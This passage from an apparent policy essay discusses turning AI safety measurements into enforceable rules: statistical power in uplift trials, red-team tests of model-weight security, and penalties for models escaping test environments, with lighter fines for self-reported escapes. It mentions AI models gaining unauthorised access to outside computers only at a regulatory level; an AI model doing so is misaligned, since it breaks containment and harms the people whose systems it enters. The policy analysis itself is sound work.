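A measurement becomes an enforceable goal only when the rules also specify the limit, how certain the result must be, and who does the testing. The second row shows why certainty matters. Suppose the rules allow a model to raise untrained people's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. The measured increase is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25, so the developer could plausibly argue that the model is within the limit. With 800 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 11 to 19, which is clearly over the limit. But a trial with 1,600 people takes time to organise, and the developer might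 have a new model ready before the trial ends.

Preventing weight theft is the easiest of these goals to enforce now. Companies already hire security firms to attack their systems, and if a test team stole the weights, the company would clearly have missed the goal. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the company had met it, so the supervisor would want to repeat the test with different teams.

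To address escapes from test environments, a law could forbid a developer to let a model gain unauthorised access to anyone else's computers, during testing or afterwards. This would be a true goal-setting rule, because the break-in itself would prove the breach and the developer could choose how to prevent it. Like the gas releases that offshore regulators count, escapes are more frequent than disasters, so a supervisor could see whether the numbers were falling. A decline would not show how much the risk of catastrophe had fallen, since a company might prevent small escapes and still be unprepared for a much more capable model.

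Heavy fines for every escape would also give developers a reason to hide escapes or avoid looking for them. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. An AI law could set a moderate fine for an escape the developer reports promptly and a much larger one for an escape it conceals.
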